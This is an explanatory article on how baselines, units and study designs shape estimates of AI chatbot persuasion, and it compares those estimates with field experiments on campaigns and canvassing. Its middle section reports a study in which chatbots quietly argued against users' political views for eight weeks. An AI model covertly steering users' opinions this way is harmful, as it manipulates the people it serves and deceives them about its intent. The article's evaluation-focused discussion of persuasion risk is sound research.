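# Choosing baselines for evaluations of AI persuasion

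## What a persuasion baseline is

Evaluations of AI persuasion measure how far an AI system, usually a chatbot, can change what people think or do. University researchers, AI developers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these evaluations. The results inform public debate about elections and propaganda. They are also relevant to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. In a typical evaluation, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again.

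The change between the two ratings is not yet a persuasion effect. People give slightly different answers when they see a question twice, and some of them guess what the researcher hopes for. So researchers randomly assign other participants to a second group, which does not get the AI's arguments, and subtract:

effect = average opinion after the AI − average opinion after the alternative

A persuasion baseline is what the comparison group gets instead of a conversation with the AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines its effects relative to such a group across three experiments with almost 77,000 UK adults. A different baseline gives a different number even if every conversation with the AI stays the same, so "the chatbot moved opinion by 10 points" is incomplete unless it also says what the other group got.

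### What an AI can be compared with

The most common baseline is a no-persuasion control, a group that gets no persuasive content and may see only a blank page. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed their control group a video on an unrelated topic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had theirs chat with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The neutral chat is the stricter control because it also subtracts any effect that a pleasant ten-minute chat has on people's answers. Outperforming any of these controls shows that the AI can persuade under the study's conditions, but not whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

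A static message, meaning a fixed text or video that does not respond to the reader, can be used to test how much conversation adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o and others conversed with the same model. Conversation moved opinion 2.94 points more than the text did, a 41% larger effect. These figures imply that the text moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so the effect of the same conversations can be correctly reported as 10 points in total or 3 points more than the text. Because GPT-4o also wrote the text, the 3-point difference measures the effect of back-and-forth and does not show how the model compares with human writers.

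To compare AI persuasion with human persuasion, a study needs a human comparator, which is a human persuader or human-made message tested on the same outcome as the AI. Chen and colleagues point out that studies of AI conversation have typically lacked one, which leaves it unclear whether chatbots pose a threat that human campaigners do not already pose. Some newer work has both kinds of baseline. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, elite debaters beat a neutral chat by 8.3 points, and the AI beat the debaters by another 4.6.

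The remaining option is the status quo baseline, which is the persuasion, if any, that people would have met if nobody had used the AI. Experiments in real elections always have this baseline, because the control group is still exposed to the campaign. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 field experiments on raising turnout and found effects 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections than in low-profile ones. They attribute this partly to contact from other campaigns. The control group may hear from nobody in a low-profile local election, but in a national one several organizations may already have knocked on the same doors, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more visit. They also think the people who still need mobilizing in a high-profile election are harder to persuade to vote.

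When an evaluation tests a persuasive chatbot, the status quo may be another chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) split 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each participant's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and also had one openly persuasive conversation. The unmodified chatbot represents what a user would otherwise have had.

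### Units

Researchers report effects in at least three units. One is points on an agreement scale, often from 0 to 100. Another is the change in the share of people who support a policy, in percentage points. The third is standard deviations, where researchers divide the shift by the spread of opinion in the sample so that studies with different scales can be compared. The first two are easy to confuse because both Hackenburg papers use "percentage points" for shifts in average agreement, which don't measure how many people changed sides.

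A change in average agreement can't be converted at a fixed rate into a change in the share of people above the midpoint, because the result depends on where people start. If everyone moves from 45 to 55 on the 0–100 scale, average agreement rises by 10 points and the share above the midpoint goes from none to all. If everyone moves from 10 to 20, average agreement also rises by 10 points, but the share above the midpoint stays at zero. Converting points to standard deviations depends on how widely opinions vary on the issue. A 5-point shift is 0.25 standard deviations where the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.17 where it is 30, so the same shift looks smaller on a polarized issue.

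The choice of unit can change how two persuasion effects compare. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that eight weeks of stealth argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. They give the equivalents on a yes-or-no policy question as 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 11 times as large as the stealth campaign's in standard deviations and about 21 times as large in percentage points, though rounding accounts for part of the difference.

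The unit of measurement can even determine which message appears more persuasive. Chen and colleagues' second experiment compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The two did not differ detectably by share of supporters (p = 0.896), but the advertisements were ahead by 0.059 points on the five-point agreement scale (p = 0.018).

### Surveys, the field, and the two steps of persuasion

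Nearly all the large AI effects come from survey experiments, in which recruited participants receive the persuasion and answer questions about it. These experiments usually involve forced exposure, meaning that participants must take in the message, so they do not test whether the message would otherwise have reached people or held their attention. The degree of compulsion varies between studies. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had to complete two turns of conversation to be paid, and they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Chen and colleagues made participants watch the human-made videos and told them to pay careful attention. Field experiments also assign people at random, but people meet the persuasion in ordinary life and can close the door or scroll past.

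The standard way to think about the difference comes from the Receive-Accept-Sample model in political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this model, a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. "Sample" refers to how people form a survey answer from whatever considerations come to mind. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller credits the two-step idea to older research and concedes that the book neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, but he maintains that the core model is sound.

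*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) describes a model in which receiving a political message depends mainly on how closely a person follows politics, while accepting it depends on their prior values. Under this model, politically aware people should be better at rejecting messages that clash with their values. The paper tests these predictions on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was free trade with the United States. The prediction about receiving messages held: 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The prediction that more aware people would be better at rejecting messages that clashed with their values failed.

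An AI evaluation needs only the distinction between the steps, not that second prediction. Chen and colleagues use the distinction to criticize research on AI persuasion for having concentrated on acceptance among people who were already in the conversation. The Canadian result adds a complication. People who receive political messages in everyday life follow politics more closely than people who don't, so they may respond differently from a paid survey sample.

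### The intention-to-treat formula

Field researchers usually cannot reach everyone they set out to reach. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to be contacted, including those never reached:

intention-to-treat effect = share reached × effect among those reached

If a campaign reaches 10% of its list and moves those people by 5 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The formula assumes the campaign has no effect on people it doesn't reach, so they count as zeros in the average.

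Researchers often estimate the effect on the people they reached by dividing the effect across everyone they tried to reach by the share they reached. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Does canvassing increase voter turnout?*, sent canvassers to registered voters in New Haven before the 1998 election and measured voting, not opinion. The canvassers reached 35.6% of the people on their list. Turnout was 46.88% among everyone on the list and 44.63% in the control group, a difference of 2.25 points. Dividing by 0.356 gives an effect of about 6.3 points among those reached.

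Comparing the people the canvassers spoke to with everyone else, instead of doing the division, would have given a gap of over 15 points. Most of that gap would not have been an effect of canvassing, because people who are easy to find at home were more likely to vote anyway. Turnout was only 40% among the voters canvassers tried and failed to reach, well below the control group's.

The same experiment can therefore yield an estimate of 2.25 or 6.33, and both are legitimate. Mann and Haenschen warn that the two kinds of estimate "cannot be directly compared", and note that the mistake is easy to make because their field conventionally reports mail and text messages one way and canvassing and phone calls the other. The two estimates can differ widely when few people are reached, and they put typical contact rates at 25–30% for canvassing and 10–12% for volunteer phone banks. In a survey experiment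 with forced exposure, the share reached is close to 100%, so the two estimates are nearly the same. Comparing such a result with an intention-to-treat effect from the field therefore assumes that the AI would reach everyone.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. In a survey experiment, a chatbot moves opinion by 12 points relative to a no-persuasion control, and a text by a human writer moves it by 9. A separate field experiment finds that a campaign advertisement moved opinion by 0.1 points on the same scale. Someone reporting the chatbot's result could compare it with no persuasion, the human-written text, or the advertisement.

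| Headline | Arithmetic | Same design on both sides? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "12 points" | 12 over a no-persuasion control | Yes |
| "1.3 times a human" | 12 ÷ 9 | Yes |
| "120 times an advertisement" | 12 ÷ 0.1 | No |

The last figure, 120, could mostly reflect a difference between two study designs. Suppose the researchers had also shown the advertisement in the survey, and it had moved opinion there by 8 points. The chatbot would then be 1.5 times as persuasive as the advertisement (12 ÷ 8). The remaining factor of 80 (8 ÷ 0.1) is the advertisement's effect in the survey, where participants have nothing else to do, divided by its effect in the middle of a campaign. Multiplying the two factors gives 120, but only the 1.5 depends on the chatbot.

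An estimated ratio is also statistically unreliable when its denominator is noisy and close to zero, because dividing by smaller and smaller numbers sends the result towards infinity (Franz, 2007, *Ratios*). Suppose the advertisement's effect of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.1, which would be very precise for a field study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. If the true value is 0.3, the chatbot is 40 times as persuasive, and if it is 0.01, 1,200 times. If the true value is slightly negative, the ratio is negative and has no useful meaning.

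Fieller's method, the standard way to put limits on a ratio, gives a bounded interval only when the denominator is significantly different from zero, which it isn't here. With a standard error of 1 point on the chatbot's effect, and treating the estimates as independent, the method excludes only ratios between about −124 and 40. For the comparison with the human writer, with the same standard error on both effects, the ratio of 1.3 has an interval from about 1.0 to 1.8. Using a formula that always returns a bounded interval would not solve the problem, since any such method can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large margin, according to proofs cited by Franz.

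Subtracting instead of dividing solves the statistical problem, because noise in the small number barely affects the difference (12 − 0.1 = 11.9 points). But the difference still compares a survey result with a result from a real campaign.

### What to make of a baseline near zero

The 0.1 in the example is plausible. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, conclude from 49 field experiments that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on candidate choice is zero. They used estimates for people whom campaigns actually reached wherever they could, so poor reach can't fully explain the result. However, they measured candidate choice, while many AI studies ask about policies, where party loyalty may have less influence.

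One can read this record as a reason for alarm. Professional campaigns spend heavily and move almost nobody in a general election, so a machine that reliably moves people by several points would be new. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) strengthens that case somewhat. It found that recent models beat standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments, where exposure to the models and the advertisements is equally forced.

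The near-zero field record can also be a reason to doubt the AI results. Advertisements move opinion in surveys too, and if little of that effect shows up in elections, the effect of chatbots may shrink in the same way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the difficulty is getting people's attention in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of real-world AI persuasion that matches the study results. But people seek out chatbots, which they have never done with campaign mail, so survey effects may not shrink by the same amount for conversations as for advertisements. It is therefore unclear whether the field record makes the AI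 results more alarming or less believable as forecasts.

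## Field experiments on campaign contact and advertising

Kalla and Broockman's best estimate, zero effect, applies only to US general elections close to election day. In other situations, the same body of experiments includes effects of 3 points or more. The fair baseline for an AI system therefore depends on which opinion the AI study measured and when.

### The 40 earlier studies

To find the earlier studies, Kalla and Broockman started with a list from a methodological article, circulated it on several mailing lists, and asked researchers from most of the studies what was missing. They included research on mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising in US elections if the design could separate the campaign's effect from other differences between voters. Most of the studies used random assignment, and a few relied on natural experiments. In every study, a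 real campaign chose whom to contact.

They converted each result into percentage points of vote share. They used the average effect for everyone where the original researchers had highlighted a subgroup after seeing the data. They then pooled the results with a random-effects model, which gives precise studies more weight and allows the true effect to differ between studies.

| Setting | Number of estimates | Pooled effect (points) | 95% interval |
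| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General election, contact in the last two months | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | 4 | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The "zero" comes from the first row. Kalla and Broockman translate that row's estimate as one voter persuaded in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Only two of the 29 estimates were statistically significant, about what they would expect from chance and mild publication bias. Experiments that used precinct vote counts averaged −0.02 points, so poor survey measurement doesn't explain the result.

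The narrow interval depends heavily on one experiment, though. Weighting the 29 estimates by their precision reproduces the published average of 0.13 points, but about 72% of the weight falls on a mail experiment that Gerber published in 2004, which estimated an effect of 0.01 points. Without that experiment, the average is about 0.4 points and the interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The average effect is still small, but the upper limit is more than twice the published one.

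The other rows are less certain than the article's wording suggests. Kalla and Broockman call the effects of early contact clearly positive, but the interval includes zero unless they drop *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* (Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn 2017), which tested seven kinds of advertising and mail. Without that study, the average is 3.16 points (1.34 to 4.99). They also call the effect in primaries clear and significant, but that interval includes zero too. Only the ballot-measure average is firmly above zero with all studies included.

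### Nine new studies at the door

The eight earlier studies of canvassing or phone calls near a general election found an average effect of −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is too imprecise to rule out either a useful positive effect or a harmful one. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization. Seven were randomized experiments. The other two compared changes in opinion between voters whom canvassers contacted and voters they did not, which requires stronger assumptions.

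In the experiments, Working America first recruited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions, so that people would not connect the survey with the later visit. Canvassers then visited them with either a persuasive script or a placebo script, which were identical until the voter came to the door. Everyone the canvassers reached with either script was sent the follow-up survey. This design directly measures the effect on people who were reached, without dividing by the contact rate.

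The persuasive script was a short conversation in which canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they planned to support, then explained the candidates' records on that issue.

The canvassers persuaded people in some elections. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points (p = 0.01). In a special election for the Washington state legislature the same year, the immediate effect was 6 points. But in the experiments that measured outcomes in the last two months before the 2016 general election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 points on Kalla and Broockman's conversion, with an interval from roughly −2.2 to 1.7.

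Incompetent canvassing probably doesn't explain the result, because the same organization raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in the same election, 43% more than expected from earlier research on canvassing.

Adding the new studies to the old ones gives an average of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66) for personal contact in the last two months and 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83) for mail, leaflets and advertising. Neither average differs detectably from zero, and the experiments don't show that a conversation persuades more people than a leaflet does.

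### Early effects and decay

Four studies measured voters more than once, and three of them repeated the contact closer to the election. The effects below are in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Same contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
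| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

All four early effects shrank, three of them to nothing. The last column is weaker evidence. Kalla and Broockman could statistically distinguish early from late contact in Ohio, but the mailers' late effect of 1.6, with a standard error of 2.2, is compatible with no change. The claim that late contact fails to persuade therefore rests mainly on the larger pool of 29 estimates.

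This timing pattern may explain part of the gap between survey and field results. Researchers usually run survey experiments outside an active campaign and measure opinion immediately. Those conditions match the first column of the table, where field experiments also find effects of 3 to 6 points. A survey effect of that size is therefore not necessarily an artifact of the survey, though it may be a poor predictor of the effect on election day.

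### Finding the voters who can be moved

Effects appeared in one other circumstance, when a campaign opposed a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and had spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. Kalla and Broockman found three such cases and warn that all of them could be flukes.

In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to identify supporters of abortion rights, many of whom did not know that the incumbent Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. The group mailed a correction only to the supporters it identified, and support for the senator's opponent rose by 3.9 points (interval 1.16 to 6.64). Most campaigns can't copy this because most voters never answer the survey.

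The other two cases come from Working America's program in 2016. In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor for a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters responded well to the flyers and white voters badly, so the organization removed many white voters from its lists. In Ohio, the organization used an earlier experiment to choose whom to visit about the presidential race, and its canvassing then had an estimated effect of 2.75 points (0.30 to 5.20). In a brief on the findings, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimated that in one state this kind of targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. This large effect would disappear in an average over all voters.

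### Television advertising in Texas

The Texas row in the table comes from an experiment by Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011). J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, summarizes the design in *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers randomize the start date and amount of its television advertising in 18 of the state's media markets. Interviewers surveyed randomly chosen voters in every market each day without mentioning the advertisements. Markets where the advertisements had not yet started served as the baseline.

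Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran, and about 6 points higher at the maximum volume. These figures average over all voters in a market, including those who never saw an advertisement. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

The experiment also shows how much a cost estimate depends on the day persuasion is measured. J-PAL calculates that a week of advertising at maximum volume cost about $3 million and would shift some 700,000 people, at less than $5 each. Few of them would still have been persuaded when they voted. Spenkuch and Toniatti, using actual vote counts, estimated that presidential advertising cost about $170 per vote.

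### Online advertising and turnout

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) randomized exposure to a whole advertising campaign, which addresses the common objection that field experiments test too small a dose. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. The researchers withheld all of this advertising from a randomly chosen control group. Their analysis covered 1.7 million voters in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group, and the people Acronym reached saw an average of 754 advertisements.

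The outcome was turnout, which researchers can check for millions of people without a survey because US ballots are secret but the record of who voted is public. The campaign changed average turnout by −0.06 percentage points (−0.30 to 0.17). This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes everyone assigned to treatment, but Facebook could match only 60% of them to accounts. Dividing by 0.6 gives an effect of about −0.1 points among those matched.

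Aggarwal and colleagues found that turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the researchers had planned to compare voters by party registration and switched to the model's scores because registration was missing for 72% of the sample. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original estimates in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. They also found a larger and statistically significant average effect on turnout when they used a different statistical method, and they attribute the difference to the method.

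These numbers are effects on turnout, and the experiment did not measure whom anyone voted for. Yet a Phys.org news report, *Study of massive 2020 digital ad campaign to impact US presidential race* (2023), stated that 0.4% more people voted for Biden and 0.3% fewer for Trump. A Trump leaner who stayed home may have turned against Trump or lost interest in voting, and the data don't show which. Using the report's 0.4% figure as a persuasion baseline would therefore compare an AI's effect on opinion with an effect on turnout.

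### Removing advertisements from Facebook and Instagram

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. The control group kept its normal feed, which included an average of 23 political advertisements a week on Facebook. The status quo baseline therefore includes the persuasion, and the estimate measures the effect of removing it.

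Allcott and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. After adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, they found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations or attitudes to the candidates. For attitudes to Trump, the interval excludes effects above 0.024 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.034 that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured for eight weeks of stealth chatbot persuasion on an economic policy.

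The result for votes is less precise. Facebook advertisements gained a party's candidate an estimated 2.0 net votes per 100 of the party's own supporters, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A voter who switches sides counts as two net votes, so these figures must be halved to compare them with Kalla and Broockman's. The halved estimate is 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.1, and its upper limit is almost four times theirs. The votes were self-reported by participants who had agreed to take part in a study.

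Among presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and 26% aimed to persuade, and campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what campaigns bought in 2020, but weaker evidence about what the same number of advertisements could do if campaigns aimed them at undecided voters.

### Why the effects are so small

Kalla and Broockman's main explanation is party loyalty. In a general election the ballot shows each candidate's party, and most voters already agree with their party on the issues they care about, so a campaign can tell them little that would make them leave it. The larger effects in ballot measures, which have no party labels, fit this explanation. So does a result from North Carolina, where canvassers left literature about two races. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations (standard error 0.08) in the nonpartisan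 race for the state supreme court and 0.07 (0.05) in the race for governor, although the difference is within the margin of error.

Voters may also be hard to persuade because they already know the candidates. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested this with 291 messages shown to 113,742 people in surveys during the 2020 presidential election. Messages were more persuasive when they concerned the candidate people knew less about. Broockman and Kalla take this as evidence that voters update on new information rather than ignoring it out of loyalty. Both explanations predict small effects late in a presidential race, but only the first predicts larger effects for an unfamiliar candidate of either party.

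Inattention explains the results of some kinds of contact better than others. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* points out that the channels campaigns can target most precisely, such as mail, phone calls and digital advertising, are the easiest to discard, block or refuse. In Acronym's campaign, only 53% of the videos played for at least two seconds with half or more of the video visible. But inattention can't explain the canvassing results, because those voters stood at the door and talked.

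The studies that surveyed voters repeatedly provide direct evidence that persuasive effects decay. Decay can explain why an advertisement in January has no effect by March, but not why contact a few weeks before the election has no visible effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then news coverage has already given voters the arguments from both sides.

Opposing campaigns could cancel out each other's efforts. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* notes that this was a serious problem for observational research, since candidates who spend heavily tend to face opponents who do the same. Random assignment removes this problem because an opponent doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group and can't respond to them alone.

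The other possibility is saturation, the effect of earlier contact from other campaigns, which Mann and Haenschen suspect in turnout experiments. Random assignment doesn't remove it. Kalla and Broockman reply that most voters in their canvassing studies had no other persuasive visit, and that campaigns still persuaded people in competitive ballot measures. This is a good argument against saturation by canvassers, but a weaker one against saturation by news and advertising, which reach people who never open the door to canvassers.

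### How minimal are "minimal effects"?

The phrase "minimal effects" goes back to studies of campaigns and mass media from the 1940s to 1960. Kalla and Broockman revive it in a narrow sense, to mean that contact and advertising have almost no average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They don't claim that campaigns are useless, since campaigns raise turnout, and candidates can change their positions or attract news coverage, which these experiments don't test. Most of the experiments measure one contact at a time, and Kalla and Broockman concede that many effects too small to detect could add up.

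Whether an effect of a fraction of a percentage point matters depends on how close the election is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 5 million voters and a campaign speaks to 1.5 million of them. If it converts one in 800 of those it speaks to, about 1,900 people switch sides, which moves the margin by about 3,800 votes because each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. If it converts one in 175, the margin moves by about 17,000. A candidate who is 12,000 votes behind would win only at the second rate, and the pooled evidence is compatible with both rates.

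Non-experimental research on television also suggests effects of this size. Taylor, in *Do campaign ads on TV persuade voters?*, cites an estimate that a 1,000-advertisement advantage raises a candidate's vote share by 0.5 points. This estimate falls within Kalla and Broockman's interval, near the top, so the two sets of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Small effects can also be worth paying for. Allcott and colleagues can't rule out that $1,000 of Facebook advertising yields as many as 30 net votes, five times the return that Spenkuch and Toniatti found for television. "Minimal" fairly describes the effect on the average voter, but these experiments aren't precise enough to show that the effects are too small to change an election result.

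### Beyond candidates and beyond the United States

Most AI persuasion studies measure views on policies, and the closest field evidence is the ballot-measure average of 3.23 points. It comes from votes on questions such as taxes, sentencing and campaign donations at the end of real campaigns, so the field baseline for policy is above zero. The evidence is limited because the 23 estimates come from only five studies, and 12 of them come from one set of mailings. Many people also have no firm view on a ballot measure before the campaign starts, which isn't true of abortion or immigration.

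Seven estimates for primaries range from 0.4 to 42 points, and the largest comes from a small study in which the candidate did the canvassing. Persuasion is probably easier in a primary than in a general election, but how much easier is unknown.

Kalla and Broockman pooled only US experiments. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with two from other countries. A study of the 2016 Berlin state election found an effect of 0.92 net votes per 1,000 advertisements shown (standard error 0.66), similar to US estimates. A study of Mexican municipal elections in 2018, where the advertisements told voters how incumbents had performed, found 23 net votes per 1,000 (standard error 14). Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. The Mexican estimate is high enough to suggest that advertising may have a larger effect where voters have less information, but it is too imprecise to establish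 this.

### A number to compare with, or a reason to expect shrinkage

A field estimate is a suitable baseline for an AI system only if it matches the AI result on outcome, timing and unit. The 0.13-point average would be suitable for a chatbot that a campaign used in the last weeks of a general election, with votes as the outcome. It isn't suitable for a chatbot that discusses housing policy with survey participants in March, because human persuaders are also more persuasive on policy issues and outside the campaign season.

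The other use of the field average is to forecast that AI effects will shrink in the field as human ones do. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers 2020) gives reasons to expect this. Research that isolates one message removes the noise of a real campaign, and it often takes place when voters' party identities are not fully engaged. But we can't calculate the discount factor, the share of a survey effect that remains in real use, from the field average. That requires testing the same message on the same outcome in both a survey and the field, and Kalla and Broockman pooled only field results.

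How well the forecast applies to AI depends on which explanation is right. Party loyalty and prior knowledge are facts about the voter, so they should limit a chatbot in a presidential race as much as they limit a canvasser. Inattention would matter less if people chose to talk to the chatbot.

The canvassing results also suggest that conversation alone is not enough to make campaign contact persuasive. Working America's canvassers talked to people face to face about the issue each voter had named as most important, yet in the last weeks of a general election they persuaded almost nobody. However, their scripts were short, and they were asking people to change their vote. Kalla and Broockman point to an exception in which door-to-door conversations about transgender people produced lasting changes in attitudes.

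## Door-to-door conversations that changed attitudes

The conversations about transgender people are an example of what campaigners call deep canvassing. A deep canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, asks what they think about an issue, doesn't criticize the answer, and trades personal stories about the issue. Randomized experiments have found that these conversations can change attitudes for months, although the changes are small.

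In 2014, the journal *Science* published a study reporting that short conversations had a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. It retracted the study after the first author admitted to falsifying details. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Broockman and Kalla discovered the problems when they tried to repeat the study. They then ran their own experiment.

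### How the experiments work

In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassing in Miami, where activists feared a backlash against a new county law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They mailed 68,378 registered voters an invitation to an online survey, and 1,825 completed it. They randomly assigned about half of these respondents to a conversation about transgender people and the other half to one about recycling. Canvassers then knocked on their doors unannounced.

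In the persuasive conversation, canvassers asked for the voter's views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when someone had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to compare that experience with what transgender people go through.

The 501 people across both groups who came to the door received invitations to follow-up surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. The surveys looked like a continuation of the first one, and only a few of their dozens of questions were about transgender people.

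The recycling conversation is a placebo, like the one in the Working America experiments. Without it, researchers can't tell which control voters would have answered the door, so they have to survey everyone on the list. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) calculate how many more survey responses this requires. If canvassers reach 20% of their list and move those people by 5 points, the difference between the full treatment and control groups is 1 point. Detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times the sample, so researchers need about 80,000 responses instead of 3,200.

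In general, if researchers assign N people, canvassers reach a share A of them, and opinion has variance σ², the variance of the estimated effect on people reached is:

without a placebo: 4σ² ÷ (N × A²)

with a placebo: 4σ² ÷ (N × A)

These formulas assume that the groups are equal in size and that everyone surveyed responds. In the example, canvassers would still need to try to visit 16,000 people to find 3,200 who answer the door. At the paper's illustrative prices of $3 per attempted visit and $5 per survey, the experiment would cost $64,000 with a placebo and $520,000 without one.

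The survey before the visit reduces the noise further, because researchers can compare people who started with similar opinions. In a canvassing experiment on abortion, Broockman and colleagues found that the average correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was 0.5 for a single question but 0.9 for an index of many questions. The index left 19% of the variation in later opinions unexplained, compared with 75% for one question, so an experiment that uses the index needs only about a quarter as many people.

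### What the design leaves out

The estimate applies only to people who complete surveys and answer the door. In Miami, under 3% of the invited voters completed the first survey, and canvassers reached 27% of those who did. In later experiments, the people who stayed to the end were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than those invited. Weighting to correct for this usually made the estimated effects larger, but it can only correct for characteristics the researchers recorded.

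The comparison also fails if the two conversations attract different people, so canvassers need to identify the voter before mentioning either topic. The comparison also requires that the placebo not affect the attitudes under study and that the same kinds of people drop out of both groups.

### What the experiments found

In Miami, the conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for how favourably people feel about a group. The treatment group was still more accepting after three months. Canvassers persuaded both registered Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvassers were transgender.

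The evidence on the anti-discrimination law is weaker. The two groups didn't differ in support for the law after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in later surveys. Once the surveys defined it, the treatment group was 0.36 points more supportive at six weeks on a scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to 6 points on a 0–100 scale. At three months the difference was 0.30, which was significant in the one-sided test they used but would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided test.

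*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) followed this with three larger experiments involving 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The table gives effects in standard deviations on an index of policy views and prejudice, averaged over the follow-up surveys. The numbers of people reached include the placebo groups.

| Conversation | People reached | Effect on those who answered | Effect on those who began the conversation | Average over everyone assigned |
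| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transgender people, Miami, at the door | 501 of 1,825 (27%) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Immigration, at the door, with stories | 2,374 of 7,870 (30%), all groups | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Immigration, at the door, without stories | Same experiment | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Transgender people, four cities, at the door | 1,858 of 8,456 (22%) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
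| Transgender people, four cities, by phone | 2,637 of 13,767 (19%) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Kalla and Broockman call the first effect column "intent-to-treat", but it excludes everyone who never answered. The last column multiplies that effect by the share of people reached, so it is the one to compare with intention-to-treat effects from ordinary campaigns.

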